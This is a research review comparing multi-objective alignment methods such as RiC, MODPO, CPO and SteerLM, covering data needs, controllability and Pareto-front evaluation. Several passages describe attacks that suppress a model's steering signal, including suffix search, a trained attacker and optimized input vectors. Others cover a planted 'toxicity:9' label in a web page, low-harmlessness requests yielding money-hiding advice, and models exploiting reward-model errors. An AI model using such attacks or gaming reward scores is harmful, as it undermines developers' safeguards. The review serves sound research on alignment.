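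Yang and colleagues argue that adding an objective to RiC only makes the prompts slightly longer. This is fair as far as computation goes, once a reward model exists, but each extra score also leaves fewer training examples that match any one combination of requested scores. MODPO's problem is that it trains a separate model for each set of weights. Covering three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 again takes 66 models, although at 4.0 GPU hours each, training them all would take a manageable 264 GPU hours.

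### Does RiC really need less preference data?

Yang and colleagues count it as an advantage of RiC that, unlike MODPO, it doesn't need "structured preference data for each objective". RiC trains on single responses without preference labels, but its scores come from reward models, so the labels are needed earlier, to train those models. For example, the two reward models that score summaries by preference rely on preferences that other researchers had already collected.

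MODPO also needs less data than the comparison suggests. It requires preference pairs for only one objective, and Zhou and colleagues point out that even these can be labeled at random. With random labels, the reward for that objective is the same for every response, so the optimum depends only on the reward models. In one experiment, they also relabeled all their pairs with two existing reward models. Anyone who can score responses for RiC can do the same, as long as each prompt has at least two responses.

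The saving therefore exists only in some situations. If a suitable reward model is already public, neither method needs new human labels for that objective. A reward model trained on a limited number of labels can also score much more text, as SteerLM's attribute model did with HH-RLHF. Pair-based methods can use such scores too, so the saving comes mostly from having the reward model.

RiC has a clearer advantage when each prompt has only one response, as in a collection of human-written answers. It can score that response and train on it, while any DPO method first needs a second response.

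A new objective, such as a company's preferred tone, may have no reward model, so either route requires someone to label examples. If the labels are preference pairs on the prompts the developer wants to train on, RACO can use them immediately. RiC would first require training a reward model, whose errors would then affect the scores RiC puts in its prompts.

### What pairs and scores leave out

A preference pair records which response was preferred, but not by how much. Responses with scores of 9 and 8 give the same label as responses with scores of 9 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labeling the same pair many times would reveal the gap, because the higher-scoring response would win 73% of the time with a gap of 1 point and almost always with a gap of 8. With one label per pair, a model can only estimate the gap from similar pairs.

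A preference pair also doesn't record how good either response is in absolute terms, so the winner may be excellent or merely less bad than the loser. Methods that use target scores need this absolute level, while methods that maximize a weighted reward do not, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A reward model trained on pairs gives scores with no natural zero, and RiC's scores can inherit this problem. DPA avoids it when choosing training responses because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

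Scores show how good each response is and how much two responses differ, but they also depend on how strictly each person rates. Suppose one response deserves a 4 and another a 3. If a strict rater scores the first one point too low and a lenient rater scores the second one point too high, the scores become 3 and 4, and the worse response appears better. If either rater had compared the two directly, their strictness would have affected both responses equally and the order would have been correct.

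For a method like CPO, even one consistently strict rater can change the labels. In the earlier example, B was preferred at a requested helpfulness of 4. If the rater had marked both responses one point lower for helpfulness, A's value would be 3 and B's 2.5, so A would win. Labels can also change if the requested scores and the ratings use different scales. Guo and colleagues give the rating scale as 1 to 5 in their main text but 1 to 10 in the appendix on training data, so anyone reproducing CPO would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

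Using GPT-4 for every rating avoids differences between raters, but all the scores share its biases. Coarse scales also produce ties. UltraSafety marks responses only as harmful or harmless, so four responses to an instruction give at most four pairs that differ in harmlessness, and none if all four get the same mark. Collecting several human ratings per response reduces noise without relying on a single judge, but is expensive. HelpSteer2, for example, needed more than 64,000 sets of ratings.

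## Controllability: whether the output follows the requested scores

Researchers often call a model controllable if requesting a higher score in the prompt leads to a higher-scoring response. But users may also need the model to match the requested score, leave other attributes unchanged and cover a useful range of scores, and a model can do one of these things without the others.

### Monotonicity, calibration, independence and range

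Suppose a tester varies the request $c$ for one attribute and keeps all other requests fixed. Let $a(c)$ be the average score that responses attain on this attribute over a set of test prompts. Each property then has a simple measure:

- **Monotonicity:** a higher request gives a higher score. The measure is the share of upward steps in $c$ that raise $a(c)$.
- **Calibration:** the attained score equals the request. The measure is the average gap $|a(c) - c|$.
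- **Range:** the request can move the score a long way. The measure is the highest $a(c)$ minus the lowest.
- **Independence:** other attributes stay put. The measure is the range of another attribute's average score divided by the range of $a(c)$. This ratio, the spillover, is ideally zero.

The next table shows results for three invented models. The tester raises the requested helpfulness from 1 to 5 and always requests a verbosity of 3. Each cell gives the attained helpfulness, then the attained verbosity.

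| Requested helpfulness | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8, 3.0 | 1.2, 1.3 | 2.0, 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.9, 3.0 | 1.9, 2.0 | 1.5, 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.1, 3.0 | 3.5, 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.1, 3.1 | 4.0, 3.9 | 3.0, 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.2, 3.1 | 4.8, 4.6 | 5.0, 3.0 |

| Measure | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that raise the score | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average gap | 1.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
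| Range | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Spillover into verbosity | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

P's output always changes in the requested direction, but so little that few users would notice. Q closely matches every requested helpfulness score, but its answers also get much longer. R keeps verbosity steady, but raising the requested helpfulness from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4 makes its answers less helpful. R's average gap between requested and actual scores is still smaller than P's, so calibration alone would be a poor guide to which model is more predictable.

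Averages can also hide errors in individual responses. If a user requests a score of 3, and half of the responses score 1 while the other half score 5, the average score matches the request. The mean absolute difference between each response's score and the requested score is 2.

Calibration is meaningful only when the user requests target scores. DPA takes a direction and RiC takes preference weights instead, so testers can only check whether the scores move the right way, how far they move and what else changes.

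### Why training may leave the numbers unused

The scores in the prompt lower the SFT loss only if they add information. For an ideal network, adding the score $r$ to the prompt $x$ lowers the expected loss on a response $y$ by

$$I(y; r \mid x) = H(r \mid x) - H(r \mid x, y).$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the score. The first term is the uncertainty given only the prompt, and the second is that given both the prompt and the response. *Steerable by Design* derives the same kind of gap for its own conditioning signals.

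If a fixed reward model gives five scores equally often, the second term is zero and the gain is $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ nats. For a 200-token response with an average loss of 1 nat per token, using the score would reduce the total loss of 200 nats by less than 1%, because the prompt and earlier tokens already provide most of the information used to predict each token.

The gain shrinks further if the prompt also predicts the score. For example, if 90% of responses to a prompt get the same score and the other four scores share the remaining 10% equally, the gain is only 0.46 nats.

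Noisy labels carry less information about the response. With two equally common labels, "good" and "bad", accurate labels carry 0.69 nats, but only 0.13 if one label in four is wrong. Noise also narrows the range of control, because a model trained on noisy labels returns some bad responses when asked for good ones.

Ignoring rare requests affects the average loss even less. If a combination of scores occurs once in 1,000 examples and ignoring it adds 5 nats to the loss each time, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats.

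The text a model has already written can also outweigh the requested score. After a rambling first paragraph, the model may keep rambling, whatever quality the prompt requests. *Steerable by Design* makes a similar point with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences that resemble Reddit can push the model towards that style, unless the model gets the source as a separate input. The requested score therefore probably matters most for the opening of a response.

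A network can still learn to use the scores, because the loss is lowest when it does, and with enough training it may learn to use them even for a 1% gain. But a low loss is poor evidence of control. SteerLM 2.0 and CPO's second stage address this problem by accounting for how well responses match the request. *Steerable by Design* instead makes the preceding text less informative by joining pieces of unrelated documents at 15% of the boundaries between text segments.

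### What happens when users change the numbers

In the single-reward trial by Yang and colleagues, requested and attained scores were positively correlated, which is evidence of monotonicity. This doesn't establish calibration, because the correlation could also be positive if attained scores levelled off at high requests, and RiC's mapping ablation suggests that they do. The trial also can't measure independence, because it used only one reward.

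RiC may have given no clear front for positively correlated rewards partly because few responses score high on one reward and low on the other. If two standardized scores are normally distributed and unrelated, about 1 response in 40 has a first score above 1 and a second score below −1. With a correlation of 0.6, only about 1 in 580 does. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness are so strongly correlated that correctness would have only about a third of its usual spread among responses with the same helpfulness.

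But a missing front doesn't always mean that the model failed to follow the request. If the same responses are best on both rewards, there is hardly any trade-off, and even a perfect model would produce a short curve. A tester could tell these cases apart by requesting a high score on one reward and a low score on the other. Users may rarely want that combination, but it shows whether the model responds to the two requested scores separately.

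Guo and colleagues ran a more detailed test on three versions of Mistral-7B: one after conditioned SFT, one after conditioned SFT and ordinary DPO, and one after the full CPO method, whose DPO stage also conditions on the request. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, for helpfulness on MT-Bench and for honesty on HaluEval 2.0, a test for invented facts.

| Request | Helpfulness: conditioned SFT | With ordinary DPO | CPO | Honesty: conditioned SFT | With ordinary DPO | CPO |
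|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 8.02 | 8.30 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 8.02 | 8.07 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 7.96 | 8.50 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.26 | 8.56 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 8.78 | 8.80 |

Conditioned SFT gives some control over helpfulness, with a range of 2.15 points, but much less over honesty. Ordinary DPO reduces the range for helpfulness to 0.37, probably because it favours the better response whatever the user requested. CPO has a range of 5.63 for helpfulness and 3.44 for honesty.

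Most of CPO's extra range comes from giving worse answers when a low score is requested. When the requested score is 5, it beats the model trained with ordinary DPO by only 0.09 points on helpfulness and 0.02 on honesty. Few users want an unhelpful answer, so the wide range is better evidence that the model follows the label than that it has a practical benefit. The same range would be much more useful for an attribute like verbosity, where people want both ends of the scale.

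CPO's steps are also uneven. Raising the requested helpfulness from 2 to 3 adds 3.21 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.05. Honesty falls by 0.54 points between requests of 2 and 3. Calibration is hard to assess because the requests run from 1 to 5 and the judge's scores from 1 to 10. If we double the requests, the average gap between requested and scored helpfulness is 1.5 points for CPO, 1.8 for conditioned SFT and 2.4 for ordinary DPO. CPO's advantage is much smaller on this measure than on range, because none of the models scores above 7 when the user asks for the maximum.

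Harmlessness has only two levels, low and high. On 200 prompts designed to get around safety training, requesting high instead of low harmlessness raised the score from 5.10 to 6.30 for conditioned SFT and from 1.56 to 7.64 for CPO. With ordinary DPO, the score fell from 7.50 to 7.20, so the label had no useful effect.

Guo and colleagues also tested CPO on all three attributes while requesting only one of them, which makes side effects visible:

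| Request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain SFT model | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 |
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |

The same request gives a helpfulness score of 7.11 here and 6.92 in the earlier table, so differences of about 0.2 points mean little. Requesting harmlessness has a far larger effect, lowering helpfulness by 2.44 points compared with the plain SFT model, even though MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions that a model can answer safely.

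CPO's training objective doesn't require this, because the goal is to maximize every attribute that the user leaves open. The cause may be the data. The harmlessness label appears mainly with prompts from the safety datasets, so the model may have learnt to treat the label as a sign of a dangerous prompt and respond cautiously. Adding harmlessness ratings to ordinary questions and answers would test this explanation.

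Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69 for CPO, but they take each attribute's score from the run that requested that attribute. None of the three requests averages more than 6.71 across the table. A user would therefore have to know which label suits a question, or combine several labels, to get the reported balance.

Another possible side effect of requesting higher helpfulness is longer output. In one published example, CPO was asked for the opening paragraph of a story about time travel and wrote four sentences at a helpfulness of 3 and thirteen at a helpfulness of 5. One example can't establish a pattern, but if raters favour longer answers, helpfulness labels could easily end up partly measuring length.

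Closer control can also lower quality. Guo and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight on matching the requested score in CPO. As they raised it, control kept improving, but quality improved at first and then declined. They considered $\lambda = 0.4$ a good compromise.

Good scores at every setting don't show that the setting affects the output. For example, Liu and colleagues scored a risk-conditioned model on the worst 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its responses, setting its risk level to match each time. On their safety task, it scored 8.54, 8.71, 9.08 and 9.19. A model with no risk setting, trained only for the worst 10%, scored 8.48, 8.68, 9.06 and 9.14. Both models' scores rise because the larger fractions include better responses.

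The setting made more difference on a movie-review task. At 80%, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the fixed one 0.79. Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, varying the requested risk level while always measuring the same fraction of responses. The scores changed smoothly and mostly in the expected direction. Tests of target scores need the same separation between what is requested and what is measured.

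### Adding control only at fine-tuning

SteerLM, RiC and CPO start from a model pretrained on text without scores. *Steerable by Design* examines whether control holds up better if it is part of pretraining, and trains a SteerLM-style model for comparison.

The main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and a separate input for control signals. These signals come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations down into many features, ideally one per concept. After filtering and grouping these features, the researchers kept 844 units, each with a description in words. During pretraining, an encoder receives the units that are active or inactive in the next stretch of text, and the part of the model that generates text can use the encoder's output. Information doesn't flow back to the encoder, so words in the prompt can't overwrite the control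 signal.

The SteerLM-style model starts from Pythia-2.8B. The researchers fine-tuned it first on ordinary conversations, then for one epoch on steered conversations, in which GPT-4.1-mini worked a randomly assigned concept into its answer to each question. The full set has 361,018 steered conversations. The researchers also added 137,001 ordinary replies so that the model would still answer normally without a label.

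Each steered prompt lists up to four of Mancelle-3B's units with levels from 0 to 10. The researchers chose them from the eight units whose descriptions best matched the concept, keeping only those that were clearly more active in the steered reply than in an ordinary reply to the same question. They dropped the 7,735 conversations that had no such unit. At test time no reply exists yet, so the prompt lists the four best-matching units. A second version, also from Pythia, describes the concept in a written instruction instead of a list.

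The test used 100 concepts that were new to Mancelle-3B, such as terms for connections in electrical circuits, with ten unrelated questions for each. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency.

The researchers then tried to suppress 50 of these concepts in the models' outputs by adding text or vectors to the prompt. A suffix search tries up to eight wordings that a language model proposes. A trained attacker uses reinforcement learning to write a suffix against one concept. The strongest attack optimizes four input vectors directly, which requires access to the model's internals. The table gives each model's concept score without an attack and the share of that score that remains under each attack.

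| Model and control signal | Concept score | Suffix search | Trained attacker | Optimized vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal from example texts | 1.31 | 92% | 96% | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a description | 1.14 | 88% | 98% | 81% |
| Pythia, written instruction | 1.61 | 85% | 69% | 33% |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style list | 1.13 | 73% | 82% | 36% |

Fine-tuning was enough when there was no attack. Pythia scored 0.45 with a written instruction before the steered fine-tuning and 1.61 after it, the highest score of any method in the comparison. The SteerLM-style list scored 1.13. When the researchers chose Mancelle-3B's units by the same simple matching of descriptions, it scored 1.10 and its fluency was lower, at 0.83 against 1.06.

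The difference between the models appears when someone tries to counteract the control. The trained attacker broke 11 of the 33 concepts that the SteerLM-style model had expressed clearly, but only 1 of 33 for Mancelle-3B with a signal from a description. Pythia with written instructions lost 21 of 47. After the suffix search, it still scored higher than Mancelle-3B (1.41 against 1.23) because it had started with a higher score.

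These results suggest that scores added at fine-tuning can work well for cooperative users but fail against determined ones. They don't show that pretraining is decisive, because Mancelle-3B also receives its control signals through a separate channel, whereas the two Pythia versions receive theirs as ordinary text. Training a model with labels in its text from the start of pretraining would help separate the effect of early training from that of the channel.

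The separate channel also has weaknesses. When the attack could also change vectors that Mancelle-3B adds inside 14 of its layers, the model's concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. The researchers also estimate that, for a dataset large enough to use only once, labelling the pretraining text would take about half as much compute as the pretraining run.

The comparison also provides little evidence about how SteerLM's numeric levels affect its output. The labels are concepts instead of ratings such as helpfulness, and the researchers kept the level fixed for each concept, so they didn't test whether a level of 8 has more effect than a level of 4. They did vary the strength of Mancelle-3B's signal. With a signal from example texts, the concept score barely changed for strengths from 0 to 2, staying between 0.26 and 0.29, then rose to 0.37 at 3, 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Early training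 evidently doesn't guarantee that equal increases in strength will have equal effects.

Training on the steered data could also have side effects. The median steered reply had 1,167 characters, compared with 338 for ordinary replies to the same questions. A model trained on both may learn to write longer answers for any concept label.

### Who should set the numbers

A model that follows requests closely will also follow harmful ones, as in RiC's bank-teller example. Yang and colleagues write that all conditional training methods share this risk. When asked for low harmlessness, the CPO model scored 1.56 on the attack prompts, below the 2.60 of the plain SFT model that Guo and colleagues started with, so the extra control made more harmful behavior available.

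In one example from Guo and colleagues, a user asked how to hide money from law enforcement. With helpfulness and honesty both set to 5, the CPO model's answer included offshore accounts, shell companies and other methods. When the prompt also requested a harmlessness of 5, the answer included a warning that doing so was illegal and suggestions for legal ways to manage wealth. They conclude that developers should consider carefully whether to give users full access to the controls.

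Users are usually the best judges of how verbose, complex or humorous they want the output to be, and a bad choice mostly affects them. Harmlessness also protects other people, who have no say in the prompt, which is a strong reason for the developer to set its score. The main argument against fixing the score is that some low scores have legitimate uses, such as the game characters and safety tests that Dong and colleagues mention. A developer could offer approved customers a separate version for these uses.

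A hosted service can fix the harmlessness score by writing it into every prompt and removing any score that the user types. It can also remove scores from documents that the model reads for the user, such as a web page containing the text `toxicity:9`. However, the attacks on the SteerLM-style model show that other text in the prompt can weaken a label's effect without changing the label, so the service also needs to check the output.

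CPO's results suggest that requesting maximum harmlessness on every prompt could make ordinary answers much less helpful. The developer could also request high helpfulness, which worked in the money example, or use a classifier to add the harmlessness label only to risky prompts. A classifier would make mistakes, so the developer would have to measure both how many risky prompts it misses and how many ordinary answers it makes less helpful.

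A safer design is to leave harmful responses out of the training data and not offer a harmlessness score. The model then doesn't learn from those responses, and it may still produce harmful text that it learnt in pretraining. But reward-conditioned SFT on harmful responses trains the model to write them on request. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can enter any scores, so the developer has to decide before training which scores to allow.

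## Quality of the trade-offs reached

A model can follow every request and still write worse answers than another model would at the same setting. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the methods' empirical fronts, the curves showing the best trade-offs each method achieved in testing. A method is clearly better if its curve lies completely outside the other's. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on which part of the front matters and how researchers measure it.

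### Comparing two fronts

One front dominates another if, for every point on the second front, some point on the first dominates it. Suppose method X reaches average scores of (5,7), (6,6) and (7,5) at its three settings, while method Y reaches (2,9), (5,5) and (9,2). X's (5,7) dominates Y's (5,5), so X serves balanced requests better. But no point of X dominates (2,9) or (9,2), so the fronts cross.

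The spread of a front is the range of scores it covers. Y's first score ranges from 2 to 9 and X's only from 5 to 7, so Y is the better choice for someone who cares almost entirely about one objective.

Hypervolume combines height and spread in one number. With two objectives, each point on the front covers the rectangle between itself and a chosen reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. With the reference at (0,0), the areas are

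$$\text{X: } 5\times 7 + 1\times 6 + 1\times 5 = 46, \qquad \text{Y: } 2\times 9 + 3\times 5 + 4\times 2 = 41.$$

X has the larger area with the original reference point, but moving the point to (−5,−5) reverses the ranking, with areas of 141 for X and 156 for Y. A lower reference point gives more credit for extreme scores. The choice of point can reverse the ranking if the fronts cross, but not if one dominates the other.

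Hypervolume also grows with the number of settings tested. Suppose two methods have the same front, a quarter circle of radius 1 with the reference point at its centre. Testing one method at 5 evenly spaced points gives a hypervolume of 0.67, and testing the other at 11 gives 0.74, a 12% increase due only to the extra points.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison isolates the training method only if the base model, data, reward models, generation settings and compute stay the same. Generation settings are easy to overlook. For example, Yang and colleagues limit answers to 128 tokens in their dialogue task, so their scores don't show how a method would do on longer answers.

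Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Even with the same dataset, MODPO learns from both responses in each pair, while RiC, according to Cheng and colleagues, starts from only the preferred ones. Equal compute is also ambiguous, because MODPO trains a model for each trade-off and RiC trains one model for all of them. And a researcher who spends much longer tuning a new method than the baseline will probably get results that favor the new method.

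### RiC against MODPO

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared RiC with MODPO on dialogue, scored for harmlessness and helpfulness, and on summaries, scored for preference and faithfulness. RiC reached better trade-offs on both tasks, with a front that lay outside MODPO's. MODPO could trade harmlessness against helpfulness, but it failed to align both objectives on summaries, which Yang and colleagues see as a sign of limited versatility.

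Poor tuning could also explain MODPO's failure. The table of training settings covers SFT, RiC and PPO but not MODPO, so readers can't judge how much effort went into tuning it. The scale of the second reward could matter a great deal. In the earlier MODPO example, a difference of 3 points gave a label a probability of 95% at the start of training. If the faithfulness scores differ by only 0.1, the probability is 52%, and training is almost the same as ordinary DPO on the preference labels. In that case, multiplying the faithfulness scores by a constant might have fixed the problem.

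Small weights cause a different problem, because MODPO's loss divides by the weight on the objective that has the labels. At a weight of 0.1, a one-point error in the difference between the two responses' scores on the other reward changes the expression inside $\sigma$ by 9. At a weight of zero, the loss is undefined. MODPO may therefore do badly near one end of the front even if it works well in the middle.

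In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran both methods with Llama-2 7B as baselines for their own method. They had an interest in beating both, but no obvious reason to favour one over the other. They cite SteerLM and DPA but did not run them. The table shows their results for harmlessness and helpfulness. A reply counts as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

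| Method | Settings | Hypervolume | Collapsed replies | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 0.361 | 31.3% | 924 |
| PPO on weighted rewards | 5 | 0.378 | 35.4% | 2,273 |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.507 | 14.0% | 514 |
| RiC | 11 | 0.633 | 41.9% | 132 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | **0.753** | **7.0%** | **56** |

RiC's hypervolume is 25% higher than MODPO's. In the quarter-circle example, using 11 settings instead of 5 raised the hypervolume by 12%, so RiC probably has a lead, but perhaps only half as large. RiC also takes a quarter of MODPO's total GPU hours, though a developer who needs just one trade-off could train a single MODPO model in about 103 GPU hours, less than RiC takes.

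However, RiC's replies collapsed three times as often. In one published example, a user describes a plan to extort money from a company's chief executive, and RiC repeatedly asks the user to explain it. MODPO answers the same prompt with only a confused question, so a low collapse rate doesn't guarantee a good answer.

Gu and colleagues also found that MODPO covered the front poorly on summaries, and they suggest that its primary objective dominates the training signal, which fits the scaling explanation above. RiC's front was also badly spread on this task, a less favourable result than Yang and colleagues' own. Gu and colleagues attribute this to RiC's rule for choosing target scores, which sets every objective with a large enough weight to its maximum. This can't be the whole explanation with two objectives, because each pair of weights still leads to different targets. The explanation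 is stronger for three objectives, where weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) produce identical requests.

### Why a method with 100 examples won

ParetoHqD, which is also a form of SFT, has the best result in every column. It represents each preference as a ray from the best possible scores towards a compromise point set by the weights. It picks the 100 responses nearest to each ray from those on or near the dataset's Pareto front, then fine-tunes a separate model on each set for 200 steps. In a second stage, three of these models generate 10,000 responses each, and every model trains on the 50 new responses that best suit its preference.

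ParetoHqD's success is evidence against one of RiC's claimed advantages, that training on the whole dataset teaches the model what each score means. Gu and colleagues argue that a dataset with mostly average scores teaches the model to write average responses. RiC's online stage adds better responses, but its filter is far more lenient than selecting 50 from 10,000. But ParetoHqD also uses a separate model for each preference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Training RiC on only the responses near the Pareto front would help isolate that effect.

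Gu and colleagues also attribute the collapsed replies to linear scalarization, which they think makes models learn conflicting patterns. Their ablation gives little support for this, because nearly all of the improvement over SFT on the full dataset came from choosing a few good examples, by either method. The collapse rate was 6.7% when the 100 examples were chosen by weighted sum and 6.1% when they were chosen with the ray, compared with 35.7% for SFT on the full dataset and 18.6% for the untrained base model.

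Selecting training examples by ray had a clearer benefit for spread. Gu and colleagues built a dataset whose front had an inward bend, and selection by ray found training examples in the bend while selection by weighted sum found none. The three-sentence summary in the opening example illustrates the same problem, which here affects the choice of training data.

### What CPO's 7.69 measures

Guo and colleagues compared several methods using the same base model, Mistral-7B, and the same alignment data. GPT-4 scored the answers on the same three tests as in the previous section. One baseline, Curry-DPO, trains on the objectives one after another.

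| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Conditioned SFT | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 6.70 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, best label for each test | **7.11** | **8.66** | **7.30** | **7.69** |

Conditioned SFT beats DPO on all three tests and ties with Curry-DPO on average. That is a respectable result for the simpler method, although the label in its prompts gives it information that the DPO models don't receive.

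As the previous section explained, CPO's composite score of 7.69 combines three runs. It is a fair measure of what one trained model can do at different settings, but no single setting achieved it. When all three tests used the same label, the model averaged 6.26 with the helpfulness label, 6.71 with the honesty label and 5.92 with the harmlessness label. A user who always requests honesty therefore does about as well as with Curry-DPO, and worse than with Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which averaged 6.92 without any label.

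Picking the best of SFT, PPO, DPO and Curry-DPO for each test in the same way gives 6.90, 8.22 and 5.14. Their average, 6.75, is still below CPO's, so CPO's lead doesn't come just from picking the best run for each test. Three DPO models, one for each objective, would be a stronger comparison, since none of these baselines was trained for a single objective.

The closest comparison for CPO is conditioned SFT, which apparently also received a label matched to each test. CPO, which adds a DPO stage, averages 0.99 points higher. Harmlessness accounts for 72% of that gain, while honesty improved by only 0.16 points.

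Another experiment is more informative about trade-offs because GPT-4 rated the same answers on all three attributes. On MT-Bench, answers from ordinary DPO were more harmless than those from a model trained only on the best-rated data (7.28 against 6.89), but less helpful and less honest. Guo and colleagues report that CPO struck a better balance than either, though they again chose CPO's label to suit the benchmark. No model in these tests was asked for the maximum on all three attributes at once, although many developers would want that as the default.

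### Other comparisons and stronger baselines

Most other independent results leave the choice between conditioning and DPO open. RiC beat PPO in Liu and colleagues' two-objective tests but had mixed results against it in Ghari and colleagues' tests, and neither comparison settles how RiC would do against DPO. Cheng and colleagues tested RiC but no DPO-based method. *MetaAligner*, which trains a separate model to rewrite other models' answers, scores its dialogue data with the same reward models as RiC but doesn't test the original MODPO. In NVIDIA's own tests, SteerLM 2.0 beat DPO on only one of four benchmarks.

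The PPO baselines in these comparisons use fixed weights, and newer results suggest that reinforcement learning can do better. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights during training, using hypervolume in one version and the objectives' gradients in another. It reports solutions that dominate those from fixed weights, with fewer training steps. Lee and colleagues also returned to PPO in 2026. RiC's lead over PPO in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it would beat reinforcement learning now.

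Methods that train on preference pairs have also improved. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents MOPO, which, like the $\epsilon$-constraint method, maximizes one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimums. It trains directly on pairs and needs no scores for individual responses. In the paper's experiments, 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with MOPO dominated the baselines.

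### Does an outer front mean better answers?

The usual evidence that a method offers users better trade-offs is a Pareto front that lies further out. This evidence depends on the assumption that a higher reward score means a better answer, which is weakest when the reward model that scores the test answers was also used in training.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better, and the other point is error. Any method that favours high scores will pick up some of this error, so its Pareto front moves outwards by more than its responses improve. Comparing fronts may therefore rank methods in the wrong order, because one method may gain more from the errors than another.

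RiC's evasive replies at full weight on harmlessness, as in the bank-teller example, may be a case of this. A reward model for harmlessness probably wouldn't give them low scores. Gu and colleagues also found that RiC's output became more repetitive as the weight on harmlessness rose.

RiC has the second-best hypervolume in their table but a collapse rate of 42%, which is hard to explain unless the reward models penalise repetition too lightly. The collapse rate is probably too crude to establish that by itself, since a sensible list of steps can repeat a phrase four times. Exploitation of the reward models can't be the only cause of the collapsed replies, because plain SFT doesn't use a reward model and still had a rate of 36%. Whatever the cause, a plot of reward scores would not have revealed the problem.

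The comparison may also favour RiC because RiC trains on the scores of both reward models used in the test, while MODPO trains on preference labels for one objective and uses a reward model only for the other. Gu and colleagues left MODPO out of their test with three objectives because they had no preference data for humour, although Zhou and colleagues had shown that random labels would suffice. This suggests that Gu and colleagues used preference data for MODPO's primary objective.

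Repeating these experiments with the same scorers doesn't remove the problem. Yang et al., Gu et al. and Cheng et al. all trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF and used the same two public reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness, both built on GPT-2 Large. A flaw in the harmlessness scorer could therefore produce the same misleading result in all three papers.

Independent judges don't always agree with the reward models. DPA clearly beat a DPO model when scored by DPA's own reward model, but the lead disappeared when GPT-4-turbo compared the answers. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' method beat RiC on reward scores and in their small blind test with volunteers. The volunteers found RiC's answers sometimes funny but off-topic, or helpful but bland. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their method is also vulnerable to errors in the reward models.

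CPO has more evidence from human raters. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness and honesty of its training data and then judged its answers, using the same scoring instructions in one experiment. Guo and colleagues therefore had people rate a sample of CPO's answers. The human ratings averaged 7.56 and GPT-4's averaged 7.69, and Guo and colleagues report more than 90% similarity between the two on every benchmark. CPO's scores are therefore unlikely to be mostly a result of GPT-4's particular biases. But people rated only CPO's answers, so the test can't show whether they would also have ranked it above DPO.

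A better test would use one set of reward models for training and another, trained on different data, for scoring. It would also have people compare answers from both methods at the same settings without knowing which method produced each answer, and report length and repetition alongside the scores.

### Why either route might win

Reward-conditioned SFT trains a model to imitate its training data, so the data limit what the model can reliably write. RiC's online stage and DPA's repeated selection can add to this data, but only responses that the current model already writes occasionally. This limit is consistent with Ghari and colleagues' explanation for RiC's poor results on molecules.

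Imitation also copies faults that the scores don't capture. If the dataset contains many repetitive replies with high harmlessness scores, the SFT loss makes such replies more probable when a user requests harmlessness. A DPO loss can lower the probability of repetitive replies when the preference data ranks a clean reply above a repetitive one. That could explain MODPO's lower collapse rate, though nobody has tested this by changing the rejected responses.

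DPO has the opposite weakness, because its loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose a policy initially gives the two responses a probability of 20% each, and all other responses share the remaining 60%. After some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response is at 10%, the rejected one at 0.1% and the rest at 89.9%. The preferred response is now 100 times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, but the model writes the preferred response half as often as before. The pair doesn't determine which responses replace it, so they could be better or worse.

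Unlike SFT, DPO can lower its loss by making a response less probable. This lets it move beyond the best responses in the data but also makes the result harder to predict. So if a dataset contains good answers at many trade-offs, conditioned SFT may be the safer choice. If it contains mostly mediocre answers that differ clearly from one another, DPO has more room to improve on them.

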